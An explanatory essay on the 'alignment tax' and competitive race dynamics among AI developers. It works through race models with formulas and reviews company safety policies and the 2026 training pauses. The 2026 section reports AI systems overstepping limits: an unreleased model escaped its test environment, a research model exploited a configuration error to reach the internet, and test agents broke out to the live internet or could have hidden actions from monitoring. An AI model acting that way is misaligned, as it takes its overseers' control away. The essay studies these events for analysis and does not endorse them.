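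Even without competition, people would have some incentive to use unsafe AI. Christiano guessed that a third of the problem might remain, because people would still want to become richer sooner. Leike points out that even a company with no rivals loses money each day it delays a product that customers would pay for.

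## Does a larger gap make developers drop safety measures?

Christiano expects developers to abandon safety measures that reduce capability too much. The simplest race models support this view, because in them the winner takes fewer precautions when precautions slow it down more. But reducing the capability lost to safety measures doesn't always make the outcome safer. Companies' actual decisions are also hard to interpret, because the capability gap was only one influence on them.

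### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

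A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by going below *s* − *D*. By going just below, it would win and get a utility of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

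*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.2, but its utility would then be about 0.2, about the same as the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win.

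In this model a unit of safety always takes away one unit of capability. To see what happens when the gap changes, we can make each unit of safety cost *k* units of capability, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. (This extension is not in the 2013 paper.) The cost *k* is then the capability gap between a completely safe design and a completely reckless one. The second team now has to go below *s* − *D*/*k* to win, and the same comparison gives

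*s* = *D*/(*ke*)

again with a maximum of 1. Halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. At *k* = 0.4 the leader is completely safe. If *k* rises to 2, the safety level falls to 0.2.

The leader gives up *ks* = *D*/*e* units of capability, which is 0.4 in this example, or less if that is enough for complete safety. This limit stays the same when each unit of safety requires less capability, so the leader adopts more safety. That is the simplest form of Christiano's prediction.

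Armstrong and colleagues varied an equivalent quantity, µ, the maximum capability a team can have. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, and a high µ means that a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so halving *k* has the same effect as doubling every team's capability, and therefore µ. They found that raising µ reduces risk whether teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or nobody's. They doubted that people could do much about µ, since it depends largely on the technology, but suggested directing research toward approaches in which risk-taking gains little. Christiano's plan to reduce the alignment tax is a version of this suggestion.

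### Close races and crowded ones

If the two teams are equally capable, *D* is zero and the formula gives a safety level of zero, however small *k* is. Each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left. Only a tax of exactly zero would prevent this, which means one team's lead over the other can matter more than the size of the gap.

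More competitors make a close race more likely. The table shows the average chance of disaster when all teams know each other's capabilities, with µ = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5.

| Number of teams | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 73 percent | 49 percent |
| Five | 87 percent | 73 percent |

Halving the cost of safety helps in both cases, but three extra competitors cancel the whole benefit.

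Enmity between rivals also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If enmity is only moderate, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

In a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms trade safety for speed more directly, since whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Firms may even keep racing when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

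A single careful company can achieve more in the new model than in the 2013 model, where a leader that raises its safety level above *D*/*e* loses to a less careful rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, presumably because they have less need to hurry, although it is hard to make such a commitment convincing.

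### How cheaper safety can backfire

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning is worth the same however capable the winner's AI is. Real companies earn more from better AI, so they might use a safety breakthrough to take new risks instead of reducing their total risk. Economists call this *risk compensation*. For example, a driver wearing a seatbelt might drive a little faster, though usually not fast enough to cancel the belt's benefit.

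Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and colleagues that includes this choice. In the model, each company picks a combination of safety and performance. A breakthrough makes any level of performance safer, but it also lets a company reach higher performance without taking on more risk than before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies accept a 10 percent risk of disaster, and a safety breakthrough would cut that to 5 percent at their AI's current performance. If one company then increases performance until its risk is 8 percent, the other may accept 9 percent to keep up, and both may end up back at 10 percent, with AI that performs better than before but is just as dangerous.

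This can't happen if the companies have already reached the highest performance they can afford, because they have no practical way to turn extra safety into performance. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are likely to be at their performance limit already. Companies that care somewhat have been holding back on performance, so a small improvement may encourage them to take more risk, and only a very large one is guaranteed to help.

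Competition could realistically use up most of the benefit of a breakthrough. It could in principle even make the total risk higher than before, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely, because it would require the breakthrough to work at every level of performance and one particular formula to determine the winner.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe another way for safety work to backfire, which doesn't require competition. A developer may decide not to deploy a very dangerous system because it is afraid to use it. Some alignment work could make the system safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it, but still too dangerous for everyone else. They call this the "dangerous valley problem".

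For example, suppose deployment would earn the developer $10 billion and bring society as a whole $30 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and society $1 trillion. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent, but society gains only if it is below 3 percent. At 30 percent, the developer does not deploy the system, and nobody is harmed. If researchers reduce the chance to 10 percent, the developer deploys the system, and society loses $70 billion on average. If they reduce it to 1 percent, society gains $20 billion on average.

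The race model can't show this problem because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI. In the model, a lower alignment tax makes a team safer, and no team can choose to stop. When developers can stop, a high tax may occasionally protect people by making a safe enough product impossible to sell.

This isn't a good argument for keeping safety expensive. If a reckless competitor would deploy the system anyway, doing so leaves society with the 30 percent risk instead of the 10 percent one. Guest and colleagues themselves want governments and foundations to support alignment research. They recommend combining this support with licenses that let regulators block deployments society would not accept, and with security that keeps reckless groups from stealing a model.

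There is little direct evidence of how often risk compensation happens in AI. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable and therefore perhaps more dangerous models. That seems plausible, since pretrained models were hard to sell as assistants. But training on feedback also made the models more useful, so we can't tell whether developers released them because they seemed safer or because customers wanted them.

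### When the tax is highest

*k* is fixed in the race formula, but Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax will rise and fall as AI becomes more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, he measures both capability and safety by the resources invested in them. A constant tax of 10 percent then means spending $10 on safety for every $100 on capability. Each technology has a curve showing the tax needed to keep it safe at each level of capability, and society has to coordinate well enough to cover the tax at its highest point.

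He adds that the curve for "safe" depends on how much risk people accept. It is lower if they accept a 5 percent chance of disaster than if they accept only 0.1 percent. If we know how large a tax developers will accept, we can read off how much risk they will run at each level of capability.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe to be low for the first AI systems about as capable as people, because those systems would struggle to gain enough power or hide a large research operation. He expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, then fall as researchers, with a lot of help from AI, learn to build minds that need little supervision.

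Cotton-Barratt expects a peak partly because AI may automate capability research before safety research. An AI developer can use a test score to check whether a new training method made the model better at programming, but it is much harder to design a score that shows whether a model is safe. He thinks this difference will shrink once AI systems are good enough to judge safety without simple scores. Will Aldred, a commenter, put only a 30 to 40 percent chance on superintelligence being good by default at the sort of philosophical judgment that avoids a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on a weaker ability, reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can test yet.

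In the two-team race, a peak like this could be very dangerous. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe while *k* is 0.4. If *k* rises to 1.6, its safety level falls to 0.25. To restore complete safety without reducing the tax, the teams would have to cut their enmity to 0.125. Cotton-Barratt recommends political work now to help people coordinate on accepting a high tax later, though he says he isn't very confident about where the peak is.

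Developers might also keep costs down by using expensive safety measures only for the most dangerous tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, specialized agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a fraction *f* of tasks costs *m* times as much as usual, total costs rise by *f*(*m* − 1). Using an agent that costs 20 times as much would raise a company's costs by 1,900 percent if it handled every task, but by 9.5 percent if it handled one task in 200. However, the company has to recognize the dangerous tasks, which attackers may disguise.

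### Lost customers and competitor clauses

The race models assume that developers weigh safety against performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures this way. A company might adopt a measure that greatly reduces performance because a regulator demands it, or ignore one that barely affects performance because no one on staff has time to build it. We therefore have to look at what developers actually do.

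Leike's example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with stricter safety restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted the rivals. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free. Even a perfect comparison would show only that customers prefer fewer restrictions. To support Christiano's prediction, we would also need to know that OpenAI loosened its restrictions because it was losing customers.

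The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic give more direct evidence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

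Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

This is probably the clearest case of an AI company weakening a safety commitment because of competition. It fits the race model well, but through *D* rather than *k*, because the revised policy makes a pause depend on how far ahead Anthropic is, and in the formula a team with a small lead also has less room for safety. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has released. Neither condition refers to how much a safeguard reduces capability, although a company would have less reason to want such an exception if safeguards didn't reduce it at all.

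A clause also shows only what a company allows itself to do, and OpenAI could keep its exception for years without using it.

### The pauses of 2026

In the same year, both companies slowed down without waiting for their rivals. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Axios reported that the pause applied to reinforcement learning for models close to deployment and lasted two weeks.

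OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

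In a pilot review earlier in 2026, outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

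Anthropic's longest announced delay came later and didn't follow an accident. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment before training began. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

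These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which evenly matched rivals take no precautions. Companies with strong competitors chose to lose weeks of training. But that is a fairly small loss, and part of it may have made commercial sense. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers is a bad product, and releasing it could expose its developer to lawsuits and new regulation, so the company may have had little to gain by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra as it was. Cotra's imaginary company Magma has the same commercial reason to prevent everyday misbehavior, and still doesn't do enough to prevent a takeover.

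Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for its delay. The company had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 16 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to UA.News' Chinese version of the article. The rise is only weak evidence that safety costs a company little, because a broker also recommended the shares and an important stock index added the company that day. The article also cites a warning that a delay beyond January might affect the business in the second half of 2027.

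### Calls for a common pace

AI companies and their employees say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

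The companies' leaders joined them on September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace and would put safety ahead of growth. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that any of the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time. They listed competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

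On November 30, Amodei proposed laws that would bind everyone. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor. OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how much smarter than people an AI may become. The limit would rise as companies proved that their safeguards worked. They said they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control of it. That amounts to a promise to accept almost any alignment tax, but OpenAI hasn't yet had to choose.

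Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the September appeal had produced no new laws and no real enforcement after eleven weeks. The companies had signed only a voluntary agreement at the White House. The article also cites reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

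Christiano's argument would lead us to expect the calls for common rules. A developer that would accept the disadvantages of safety measures if all its rivals did too has good reason to ask for a law requiring them. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. On this account, a company's support for regulation can be both self-interested and sincere.

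David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company is using regulation to protect itself from smaller competitors. Compliance has fixed costs that only a big laboratory can absorb. A $20 million audit, for example, would add 0.2 percent to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion on development, but 40 percent to those of one that spends $50 million. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the line should be.

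A slowdown might also save the laboratories money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors can more easily see a path to profit if the race slows. But competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to slow down together, because the agreement could count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A company that refuses to join one may therefore fear prosecution rather than falling behind.

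### Why these cases don't settle the question

No case isolates the effect of the gap's size. When OpenAI paused, it had just learned that its models were more dangerous than it thought, so both its estimate of the risk and what it had to give up to address it changed. When Anthropic revised its policy, the relevant condition was its lead. Neither company has published an estimate of how much capability it would have gained by going ahead, so we can't say that OpenAI would have accepted an 11-day pause but refused a 110-day one, however likely that seems.

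The public record is also biased, because companies announce the safety measures they adopt and seldom describe the ones they rejected because the tax was too high. If developers drop every measure with a tax above 10 percent, outsiders will see only the measures with a small tax and might conclude that the tax is always small. Developers also change high-tax measures before using them. Anthropic reworked its early classifiers, for instance, so we can't infer from their final refusal rate how high a rate the company would have accepted.

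### Forecasts of what developers would pay

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano predicted that developers would be willing to spend 5 to 50 percent of their total investment on alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. If making an AI safe took 20 percent of a developer's resources, developers would spend far too little under Alfour's forecast, while under Christiano's they would spend enough only if the risks looked serious enough.

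They disagreed less about delay. Christiano guessed that concern about significant but subtle risks would slow development by 3 to 6 months. In his median scenario among those that end badly, he expected a delay of 1 to 2 years, and he thought anything longer would run into institutional and political obstacles. Alfour agreed with these estimates and said a big part of the reason was that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were at the frontier and concerned about the risks.

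The delays announced so far are shorter than Christiano forecast. OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than four weeks and affected different kinds of training. Anthropic's planned six weeks are half the low end of Christiano's range for subtle risks. A longer delay could still come, since Christiano was forecasting the response to much stronger evidence than existed in 2022, such as tests showing that an AI had some real chance of carrying out a coup, and experiments in which a model behaved well until it was smart enough to disable its overseer. He thought such evidence would convince the leading companies, but Alfour expected people to dismiss the experiments because they didn't involve the system already in use.

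The 2026 incidents happened outside the laboratory, so nobody could dismiss them as artificial, and OpenAI paused in response. But Alfour's main worry was that money and concern would not lead to useful research. He thought that after a small accident, it was hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations. Christiano predicted that Alfour would say future investments weren't real alignment. They could easily have the same disagreement about the engineers Anthropic has moved, since some now work on compliance and security, which can make a company safer without making its AI more aligned.
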